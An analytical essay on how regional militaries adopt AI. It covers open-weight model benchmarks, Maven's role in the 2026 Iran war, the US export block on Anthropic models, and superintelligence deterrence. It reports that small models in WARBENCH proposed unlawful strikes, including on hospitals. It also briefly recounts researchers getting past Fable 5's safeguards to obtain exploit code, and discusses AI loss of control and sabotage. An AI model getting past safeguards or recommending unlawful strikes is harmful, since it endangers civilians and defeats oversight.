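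Abraham (2024) reported in the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 that a system called Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the intelligence officers Abraham interviewed, it marked as many as 37,000 people. A sample check had found it right about 90 percent of the time. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 of those people had no link to an armed group. Officers sometimes spent 20 seconds on a name. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and describes the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

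According to Abraham, Lavender looks for patterns in phone use, contacts and movements, which fairly conventional machine learning can do. Israel could find these patterns because it had watched Gaza's population for many years, and it could act on the results because its aircraft flew over the territory almost unopposed. An Indian agency with the same software would have neither advantage against Pakistan.

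It is also doubtful that more targets meant better results. A longer list lets an air force bomb for longer, but Israel bombed for two years without bringing the war to a quick end. Kochavi's figures count the targets produced, while battlefield value depends on what striking them achieves.

### Tests of adapted open-weight models

Researchers' tests of language models on military work have been more careful than armies' accounts of using them. An early example is ChatBIT, which researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences built on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that they adapted it for military dialogue and for intelligence from public sources. ChatBIT outscored Vicuna-13B, a civilian model built on the same base, on two measures, BLEU and ROUGE. When both models were asked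 about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the lab's work correctly and Vicuna-13B got it wrong.

ChatBIT's test results were weak evidence even in 2024. BLEU and ROUGE count how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model can score well by using the right vocabulary and still be wrong about a missile's range. Beating a free model of the same size also doesn't show how far ChatBIT was behind the best models at the time. The researchers still called it ready for use in answering questions and analysing situations.

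Cheung also describes work at AVIC, a Chinese state aircraft maker, in which Llama 2 chose the general settings for jamming an enemy radar and a smaller program made the split-second adjustments. In simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by 25 to 31 percent. This split may suit regional forces because the split-second adjustments aren't delayed by a large model.

FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells AI to armed forces, made a much stronger comparison in *EdgeRunner 20B*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, then compared the resulting model, EdgeRunner 20B, with GPT-5, one of the best models in the world at the time. They tested both models on infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, each at three levels of reasoning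 effort, which gave twelve comparisons. EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven.

A statistical tie is weak evidence that the models perform equally well. The cyber test had only 142 questions, so although the small model made about 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, the margin of error was wide enough for the result to count as a tie. In medicine at high effort, where GPT-5 clearly won, the small model made around 70 percent more errors, a difference that would matter to a medic. On the 5,000 general questions, which give a more precise result, the small model made about five percent fewer errors than GPT-5 at both medium and high effort.

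The company keeps its questions secret, and another AI model graded the answers. But the result makes sense, because most of the questions have an answer in official doctrine, and fine-tuning is good at teaching a model such material. The base model runs at 95 tokens a second on a good laptop, so a unit with no network could use a model that answers doctrine questions about as well as GPT-5 did.

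South Korean researchers got a similar but less favourable result with a smaller Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Park, In and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *SALUTE* with funding from Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence electronics company.

| Model | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | Average score for written answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before adaptation | 72.0% | 56.0 |
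| Qwen3-30B, not adapted | 78.1% | 62.8 |
| Salute-LLM, the adapted 8-billion-parameter model | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 72.3 |

Adaptation improved the model more than nearly quadrupling its parameters did, but it closed only about 70 percent of the gap to GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions and about half of it on written answers. Nearly all the training material was American and in English, so a South Korean headquarters would have to repeat the work with its own documents. Park and colleagues offer the model for research and advise against using it in real operations. The comparison with GPT-5 is also dated, because the best closed models have improved a great deal since its release in August 2025.

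Frontier models have a larger advantage in planning tests. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 tactical situations based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. It scored each plan from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.71, and Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, which runs on a laptop, scored 0.22. Claude led DeepSeek by 0.09 in open country and by 0.16 in cities, so a better general model seems to matter most in the hardest situations.

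The small models also proposed more illegal attacks. Claude complied with the laws of war in 92 percent of the cases that tested them, DeepSeek in 82 percent, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B in 31 percent. Llama's rate fell to 7.5 percent when Li and colleagues compressed the model to four bits per parameter. It sometimes authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that they were protected.

Differences in the models and tasks could explain both EdgeRunner's near-parity and Phi-3's collapse. EdgeRunner 20B is several times larger than Phi-3, was trained for military use, and answered questions about doctrine, whereas WARBENCH tested very small general models on working out what to do. An army could probably do much better than Phi-3 with an adapted model on one server, but it is still unclear whether that model could match a frontier model at planning.

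All of these tests differ from battle in ways that tend to make the models look better. Someone has already written down the relevant facts, and nobody is trying to hide them. When Li and colleagues removed or contradicted part of the intelligence, performance fell sharply. Their small models also took around 30 seconds to produce a plan, which is far too long to respond to an incoming missile. Three of the nine models in the test, including the winner, also served as its judges, although they followed checklists that experts in military law had written.

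A high score on doctrine doesn't guarantee lawful conduct either. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and found serious gaps. Several regional armies would use the same models, often with fewer lawyers to catch the mistakes.

### A frontier model at war in Iran

The best evidence against the claim comes from the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The attackers used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Claude, then a frontier model. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and intercepted messages in one display, proposes which unit should strike and with what weapon, and uses damage reports to draw up new target lists within minutes. With its help, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according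 to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If those people worked 40-hour weeks, that is a thousandfold saving in labour. Palantir sells the product, and the four hours presumably exclude the work of people who check the plans. But even a fiftyfold saving would let an air force respond to a moving enemy in ways that unassisted staff can't.

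It is less clear how much of the speed came from Claude. Klare describes commanders using the combined system to generate and rank lists of targets, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes roughly 1,000 target suggestions on the first day to the model. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more limited role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents for the rest of the system. The New York Times (2026) likewise reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

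The more modest account seems more likely for the first day. Albergotti writes that the United States had built its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades, using thousands of people to gather intelligence and study satellite pictures. Maven could plan 1,000 strikes quickly because most of the targets were already in the database. Faster planning can't make up for a shortage of known targets, and O'Connor reports that by July the American commander had told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted.

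The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, after a dispute over safeguards, and Sankar says that it replaced them with no effect on operations. The replacements include models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. That suggests no single frontier model was essential, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon could do without all of them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the department has been deploying frontier models tuned for military use, so it evidently thinks they are worth having.

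A regional army could now download a model comparable to the one in Maven. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about half a year for general work, and the war began more than nine months ago, so the best open-weight models today are probably about as capable as the closed models of last February. The army would still lack Maven itself, American satellites, the decades-old target list and thousands of long-range weapons. India says it struck nine sites on the first night of its 2025 fighting with Pakistan. Software that plans 1,000 strikes a day would have saved its staff some work, but it could not have supplied the missiles for that many strikes.

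Speed did not bring the United States a victory either. Nine months later, Iran is still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Israel, which fought alongside the Americans, could draw the same lesson about its own software.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Klare puts the toll at more than 170. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that some analysts had noticed the school's new walls, separate entrance and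 playground, but nobody recorded the change in the main targeting database.

Officials and reporters disagree about how much AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile and review target lists. Later reports describe a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site and that the Pentagon's inquiry had found rushed schedules and heavy reliance on AI. Three people told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). By late November, the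 Pentagon had not published its findings.

These accounts can all be true. Maven could have recommended the school because the database still listed it as military, and hurried officers could have approved the recommendation for the same reason. A more capable language model alone would not have fixed that. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search turned up the school. That is plausible, but someone would have had to connect the model to the internet or to the analyst's note, which The Decoder says was in a system that did not exchange data with the others. With that connection, a good open-weight model could probably have made the check too.

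### Which armies can use what they buy

If models are easy to obtain, something other than access must explain why some armies get more out of them. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require extensive reorganisation, so few navies have them. An innovation that is cheap but requires major reorganisation spreads to forces that are willing to change, which are often young or under pressure.

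This theory fits the cases fairly well. Azerbaijan could add TB2s to its forces without reorganising everything else, and dozens of countries have since bought them. Ukraine, fighting for survival, reorganised its units and purchasing around small drones. Maven began in 2017 and had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but after nine years and vast spending, the Pentagon still had databases that couldn't exchange data. India's three services have long struggled to share commands and equipment, so they will probably find targeting software harder to adopt than drones. The theory's weakness is that a force's willingness to change is hard to measure beforehand, which makes successes easier to explain than to predict.

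Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily. Imperial Germany could match British battleships within a few years, but China struggled to reproduce American stealth fighters even after stealing designs, because much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of engineers and firms. Anyone can copy an open-weight model exactly in an afternoon, but an army faces a similar difficulty when it has to connect the model to its radars, radios and missiles. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, Pakistan had reduced that problem by buying its fighters and missiles from one supplier, while India flew French, Russian and domestic equipment that was harder to link.

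Their argument applies less well to Ukraine, where small firms and volunteers built effective drones from commercial parts. Those drones are much simpler than a stealth fighter, so the case limits the theory more than it refutes it. It suggests poorer states will catch up first in cheap guided weapons and last in systems that combine intelligence from every source.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding (2024) studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have many uses and keep improving. Ding finds that countries gained most from them by training many ordinary engineers and spreading the technology through the whole economy, even when other countries made the first breakthroughs. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) extend the argument to armed forces and expect the military effects to be broad but slow to arrive.

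On this theory, India should eventually get more from the same downloaded model than Pakistan does, because it has far more engineers and a much larger software industry. The air fighting in 2025 showed no such advantage, but it lasted only four days and AI mattered little in it, so it is a poor test of a theory about decades. IDSA's advice for the near term is compatible with the theory. It recommends that armed forces adapt civilian models with companies' help, because commercial models would be far ahead by the time an army had built its own. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposing view that armies must develop their own models to protect secrets and prevent tampering. Adapting an open-weight model on a closed network addresses much of that concern, but the original developer could still have hidden something in the model.

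A better model helps most in an army that already has good sensors, connected databases, plenty of precise weapons and staff who trust the software about as much as they should. Among the regional states, Israel comes closest to this, and South Korea is probably next. Those two therefore have the most to gain from access to American frontier models, while Pakistan and Iran would do better for now to spend the same money on radars, data links and drones.

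## What happens when a supplier withholds AI

Israel and South Korea would gain the most in war from American frontier models, so they would also lose the most if Washington withdrew them. Some people infer from this that dependence itself will push regional states into frontier training. The argument has four premises:

1. A foreign developer, or its government, can withdraw a closed model at any time.
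2. Some capabilities that matter in a conflict exist only in closed frontier models.
3. A rival may keep its access when the state loses its own.
4. Nothing short of its own frontier model would protect the state.

Until June 2026, the first premise was mostly a guess about what Washington might do.

### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export-control directive required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff.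 The company could not sort users by nationality, so Americans lost access too. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times (2026). The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that this rule is an odd fit because it concerns a short list of countries, while the order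 covered citizens of every foreign country, including allies.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The administration says Anthropic failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic and the administration each have an interest in their own account.

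On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of exempt institutions "at any time". The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*).

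The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. So for four days, some American organisations could use Mythos 5 while foreign governments could not. Some foreign partners may have waited longer, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the US government on 30 June.

The order may not have been lawful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that a bill in Congress would create the power on which the order seems to rest. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. But the block ended a week later, and an army that lost a model during a crisis probably could not wait for an American court to rule. The head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that the order had not gone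 through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

### What a state would have lost

The June block confirms the first premise. A single US government department, acting alone, withdrew a commercial product from US allies without notice.

The block supports the second premise only temporarily. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Axios reports that losing access to it set back allies' cyber capabilities. Even if the block had been permanent, a state could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than five months later. That model did about as well as Mythos 5 in the British government's tests. The best closed models had improved by then, so the state would still have been behind. But a frontier programme started in June would not have helped any sooner, and South Korea's programme doesn't begin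 until March 2027.

For most other work, customers could fall back on a slightly older model. Switching is harder if their software calls the newest model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to search their internal tools and automated workflows for these automatic calls. An army would also want to test the replacement before using it for anything important.

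The third premise, that a rival may keep its access, was false in June. The order treated Indians, Pakistanis, Israelis and Emiratis alike, while Iran and North Korea were already under embargo and had no lawful access to lose. But a block on all foreigners can still weaken South Korea's defences and leave a North Korean hacking unit as strong as before, because no supplier can cut off a unit that uses downloaded weights.

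Washington could also withhold models selectively. It already sorts countries into groups for chip exports, and in June it approved access to Mythos 5 organisation by organisation. In future it might approve access for the Emirates but not Pakistan. Pakistan would then probably fall back on Chinese open-weight models, which would hurt it most in cyber operations.

### South Korea's cybersecurity model

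On 16 July, about two weeks after the block ended, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a Korean cybersecurity model by the end of the year, made by training the country's existing sovereign models on security data. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) presents the plan as a response to the American block. The block probably hastened the plan more than it caused it, since Korean security companies already had trouble getting access. *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건* (박, 2026) reports that their foreign competitors work with OpenAI and Anthropic and use the newest models, while Korean firms struggle to get the same terms. Some public bodies also avoid foreign AI because they don't want to send sensitive security data abroad.

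Bae said on 20 July that fine-tuning existing models would be enough to find a wide range of vulnerabilities, and that public bodies would start using the resulting model before the end of the year (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). He treated a model comparable to Mythos as a separate and much more expensive goal. He also warned that China might one day close its open models, and said frontier models are "almost like nuclear weapons".

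By September the project had expanded beyond fine-tuning. The ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, and offered it up to 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips for ten months (The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026)). Naver is adding 4,000 of its own, worth about 200 billion won (roughly $150 million). That is about four times as many chips as each company has in the national model competition.

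The consortium plans two models of about 700 billion parameters each, with Naver's specialising in defence and LG's in attack. LG's model will look for weaknesses and routes into a system, Naver's will try to detect and block the attack, and engineers will repeat the exercise to improve both. LG is further training an existing model, while Naver is training one from scratch. Naver executives said South Korea needs a model it can use in a national crisis without relying on foreign ones (장, 2026, *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것*).

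The consortium's data may be worth more than its chips. The consortium has collected about 830 terabytes from power companies, financial institutions, telecoms firms and others, and wants to add records of how experts dealt with real attacks. Foreign developers would have trouble getting most of this data.

The consortium wants to match the world's leading models on security tests, according to ETNews' *네이버-LG, 18일 보안 특화 AI 개발 착수…“세계 1위 도전* (2026). But 장 reports that LG's attacking model is meant to reach at least 80 percent of GLM-5.3's performance on CyberGym, a test that uses vulnerabilities in real software. This is probably the target for an interim review in February 2027. Meeting it would give South Korea a model somewhat worse at attack than GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can already download for free.

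Kim Seung-joo, a security professor at Korea University, told 박 that the government should decide whether it wants to use domestic models or build a world-class cybersecurity AI. If it wants the latter, Kim argues, it should not insist on particular domestic models. Fine-tuning the Chinese model GLM-5.3 would presumably be quicker and cheaper, but the consortium includes the company that runs South Korea's nuclear power stations, and that company has good reason to be wary of giving a Chinese model access to its networks.

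The finished model will miss the original deadline. ETNews reports that first results are due in 2026, the review in February and completion in July 2027. An early version could still reach some public bodies in December, but there was no public sign of one at the start of the month. On 2 December the science ministry announced free AI services for the public, due on 15 December (The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026)), but those come from a different project.

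South Korea's reaction therefore only partly supports the argument from dependence. Fear of losing access quickly led to large-scale training. But Naver is willing to give up some ability in science and mathematics to do better at security, which is sensible for a specialised model but the opposite of what a frontier developer would do. The consortium also plans to release its work as open source, according to 김 (2026), in *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정…공격·방어 '투트랙' 개발*. North Korea will be able to download whatever is released, including the attacking model unless the consortium holds it back.

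### The Indian debate

India was arguing about dependence long before June. In the late 1980s the United States restricted India's purchases of Cray supercomputers, partly because it feared they would help weapons research. India started its own programme and had a working machine, the PARAM 8000, by 1991. This supports the view that denial makes a country build its own technology, but the machine's processors came from Inmos, a British company. An Indian frontier model trained on Nvidia chips would leave India similarly dependent on a foreign supplier.

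A more recent case involved ordinary office software. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had no part in the EU's decision. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Srinivasan argues for Indian models because of this kind of risk, and wants working fallbacks more than a place at the frontier. In 2024 Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, argued instead that India should leave Silicon Valley to spend billions on large models and should itself concentrate on small models and applications. The June block weakens the assumption that Silicon Valley will always be allowed to sell, but not Nilekani's point about cost. Applications built on open weights would have kept running throughout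 the block.

India may be most exposed commercially. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT company, will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build products on it for banks and healthcare companies, according to Anthropic. A long block would hurt that business immediately, and an Indian model with 26 billion parameters would be a poor substitute.

### Slower ways to withhold AI

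| What the supplier withholds | When the user feels it | What the user still has |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model | At once | Older models, other suppliers, open weights |
| Cloud storage and computing | Within days | Its data, if it moves them in time |
| New chips | After months or years | The chips and models it already owns |
| Updates and parts for a weapon | After weeks for a jammer, years for an aircraft | The weapon as last updated |

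In September 2025, Microsoft ended some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit, under its own terms of service and without a request from Washington. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. The newspaper later reported that the unit had moved the archive out within days of the first story and planned to use Amazon instead. An American company can therefore enforce its rules against a close US ally, but the damage is small if a competitor sells nearly the same thing.

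Denying a country chips works much more slowly than cutting off its access to a rented model. India would keep the 38,000 chips in its national facility and could still run models on them, though they would fall further behind newer chips each year. A domestic model is therefore more secure than a rented one even when both depend on Nvidia, because a state that loses its chip supply has months or years to respond.

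Purchased weapons last longest without their supplier. Iran lost American support for its F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution but still flew them through its eight-year war with Iraq, partly on smuggled and home-made parts. Newer weapons depend more on software. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and reportedly also stopped updating the radar jammers on Ukraine's F-16s. A jammer needs new data whenever the enemy changes its radars, and a drone that recognises tanks also needs new data when the enemy changes its camouflage. Putting AI into a weapon therefore tends to give the seller more influence over the buyer, unless the buyer can retrain the model without the seller's help.

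Turkey's experience with drone cameras suggests how a regional state might respond if a supplier withheld AI. Canada suspended exports of the cameras used on Turkey's TB2 drones during the 2020 Karabakh war and cancelled the permits in April 2021. The Turkish company Aselsan supplied a replacement, and Turkey went on selling TB2s around the world. Turkey replaced only the part it could no longer buy, without trying to match Canada's optics industry as a whole.

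### What protection is worth buying

Protection against a cut-off works like insurance. Let p be the chance in any year of a cut-off during a serious crisis, L the damage that the protection would prevent, and C its yearly cost. The protection is worth buying if

p × L > C

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5 percent. Matching a leading developer's research costs at least $20 billion a year, so a frontier model would have to prevent at least $400 billion of damage to be worth building, about a tenth of India's yearly output. L counts only the damage that a free model half a year older would fail to prevent. A hundred eight-chip servers running stored open weights would cost about $21 million to $63 million a year at the rental prices used earlier, so they would have to prevent between $420 million and $1.3 billion of damage to be worth buying.

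A government that fears for its country's survival may put L far above $400 billion, and the Israeli government might do so. But Washington is most likely to cut off Israel during a war that it wants Israel to stop. It would then probably also withhold bombs and aircraft parts, which a homemade frontier model could not replace.

A state can store open weights or fine-tune an open model without doing frontier training. Stored weights are the obvious first purchase for every state considered here, but somebody has to download new models as they appear, test them, and keep the applications compatible, or the fallback will fail when the army needs it. Fine-tuning an open model on local data costs a little more and suits jobs where the state has data that nobody else has.

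Using several suppliers helps only if they answer to different governments. On 26 June, a customer with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI would have had restricted access to both companies' newest models. Pakistan can combine American and Chinese models fairly easily, but South Korea and Israel would find that harder because Washington might object.

A state can bargain for guaranteed access at little expense, but the guarantee can't be very firm. No contract with Anthropic binds the Commerce Department, and Lutnick kept the power to remove even approved American organisations from the list. A state is safer if cutting it off would also hurt the United States. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Nvidia does much of its research in Israel, so both countries have much more to bargain with than Pakistan.

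A state would be in the frontier race only if it had its own general model and kept it close to the best in the world. It is most likely to enter the race through a specialised cybersecurity model, because such a model has to keep up with attackers' models.

The fourth premise would become much more plausible if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, as Bae thinks they might. A state that had lost access to American models would then have no newer models to download. South Korea's planned frontier project makes the most sense as protection against this, because, according to Nam, it aims to compete with the models that South Korea would lose.

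## Whether regional states matter to deterrence over AGI

Other governments could have a reason to attack South Korea's planned frontier project if it went much better than its planners expect. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence through sabotage, rests on the threat of such attacks. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, but a state can become involved in MAIM without training a model. Iran came close in March 2026, when its drones hit American data centres in the Gulf.

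### How sabotage would deter a project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They start from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work) could develop new weapons so quickly that nobody else could resist it. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

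They then assume that other governments would recognise the danger and learn of the project before it succeeded. Governments already spy on each other's technology, and a frontier project needs huge data centres that are hard to hide. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

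Rivals must also be able to do real damage, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they could. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be built underground easily, security at most developers is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. An attacker would probably start with covert sabotage or a cyberattack and use missiles only if that failed.

Finally, the government behind the project has to back down rather than go to war over it. If it expects to lose the project, it may prefer to develop AI slowly and let its rivals inspect the work. Under MAIM a state threatens to strike first, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this threat to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

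In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney puts numbers on the deterrence argument for the United States and China, the two states it fits best. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then give way. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they are a useful benchmark because a regional state would find it harder than China to set back American AI or make Washington give way.

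### What makes a state a party

A state is fully a party to MAIM if it has a project that others fear, can see and damage rival projects, and has something to lose. Fear of domination gives a state a reason to attack, but it may hesitate if retaliation could hit its own cities and power stations.

A government thinking of building superintelligence would weigh the prize against the risk. Let G be what it would gain by finishing, K what it would lose if rivals stopped it, and s the chance that they would. On a simple calculation it goes ahead if (1 − s) × G is greater than s × K, so sabotage deters it only if

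s > G / (G + K)

To deter a government that values the prize at nine times the possible loss, rivals need a better than 90 percent chance of stopping its project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one researcher at an institute that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, doubts that even a great power could manage that. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, and their hardware is spread over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. The essay acknowledges that a cautious government might give up at a lower risk of being stopped than this calculation suggests.

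Suppose an attack would lower the chance of domination by an amount a, domination would do the attacker harm D, and the attacker expects retaliation to do it harm R. It attacks if a × D is greater than R. China could hope for a large a. A regional state that can reach one American data centre out of dozens might lower the chance of domination only from 50 percent to 49, so domination would have to be more than a hundred times as bad as retaliation for the attack to make sense.

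| State | A project that others fear | Sight of rival projects | Means of damaging them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, or nearly | Good | Cyberattacks, long-range missiles |
| South Korea | Planned, and modest | Limited beyond North Korea | Withholding memory chips |
| India | No | Limited | Missiles that reach Pakistan and China |
| Israel | None known | Good in the Middle East | Air strikes and cyberattacks in the region |
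| Iran | None known | Limited | Drones and missiles that reach the Gulf |
| North Korea | None known | Perhaps some, through hacking | Cyberattacks, nuclear missiles |

None of the five regional states is a full party to deterrence over AGI, because nobody fears its AI project enough to bomb it. Several have some means of damaging others' projects, and all six states have something to lose. These are rough judgements from public information.

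The usual objections to MAIM apply with more force to regional pairs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a government could miss a rival's breakthrough or mistake ordinary activity for one. Better algorithms are harder to detect than chips and buildings, and DeepSeek's progress in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Pakistan's intelligence services have far fewer satellites and analysts than America's for watching an Indian data centre. They would see the building and the power lines, which look much the same whether the data centre serves a bank or a laboratory. Since neither country is close to a breakthrough, a false alarm is more likely than a missed breakthrough.

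Deciding where to draw red lines is also a problem. According to MIRI, *Superintelligence Strategy* lists expert-level virology, highly sophisticated cyberattack and fully automated AI research among the critical capabilities. A regional state could acquire the first two by downloading a model. If a Chinese company published the weights of such a model, any government that had promised to sabotage whoever crossed those lines would have to threaten dozens of states at once. A line at fully automated research is more practical because crossing it takes so much compute, but no regional state is near it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deliberately vague line can still deter, as American threats over cyberattacks on the power grid seem to. Vague lines work better, though, for a state whose retaliation is already widely feared.

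Delaney expects China to escalate gradually, so that Washington could see how serious it was and negotiate. Gradual escalation is harder between neighbours. A missile can cross from Pakistan to India in minutes, and either army might mistake a data centre failure for the start of a larger attack.

### A state that builds its own

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) gives a bleak account of what middle powers (states with some global influence, but much less than the two superpowers) can do. It assumes that once progress is fast, outcomes depend almost entirely on access to AI. When AI does most AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader pulls further ahead until it can defeat everyone. A race between the superpowers then ends in victory for one of them, loss of control over the AI, or a war started by the side falling behind.

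In this model, middle powers have a slim chance of competing and can't make the superpowers stop by acting alone. They may end up making a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with one superpower and hope it wins. Even if that superpower wins and keeps control of its AI, the middle power has no defence against it afterwards.

Much of this follows from the assumption that a single factor decides the outcome. In the model, the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate research. So the claim about regional states needs testing separately under fast and slow progress.

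Suppose an American developer automates its research in January and the United States has a decisive lead by July. By the earlier estimate, a state that steadily spends a twentieth as much as the leaders would be ten and a half months behind and would automate its own research in mid-November. To reach that point by July, still six months after the American developer, it would have to spend nearly a fifth as much as a leader. That is about $3.7 billion a year, close to the public money South Korea has planned for its whole frontier project, and the sum would have to triple every year.

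Under those conditions, a regional state that builds frontier AI hardly affects deterrence, and its rivalry with a neighbour does not change that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a decisive advantage as replacing anarchy among states with hierarchy. India and Pakistan would both rank near the bottom of that hierarchy.

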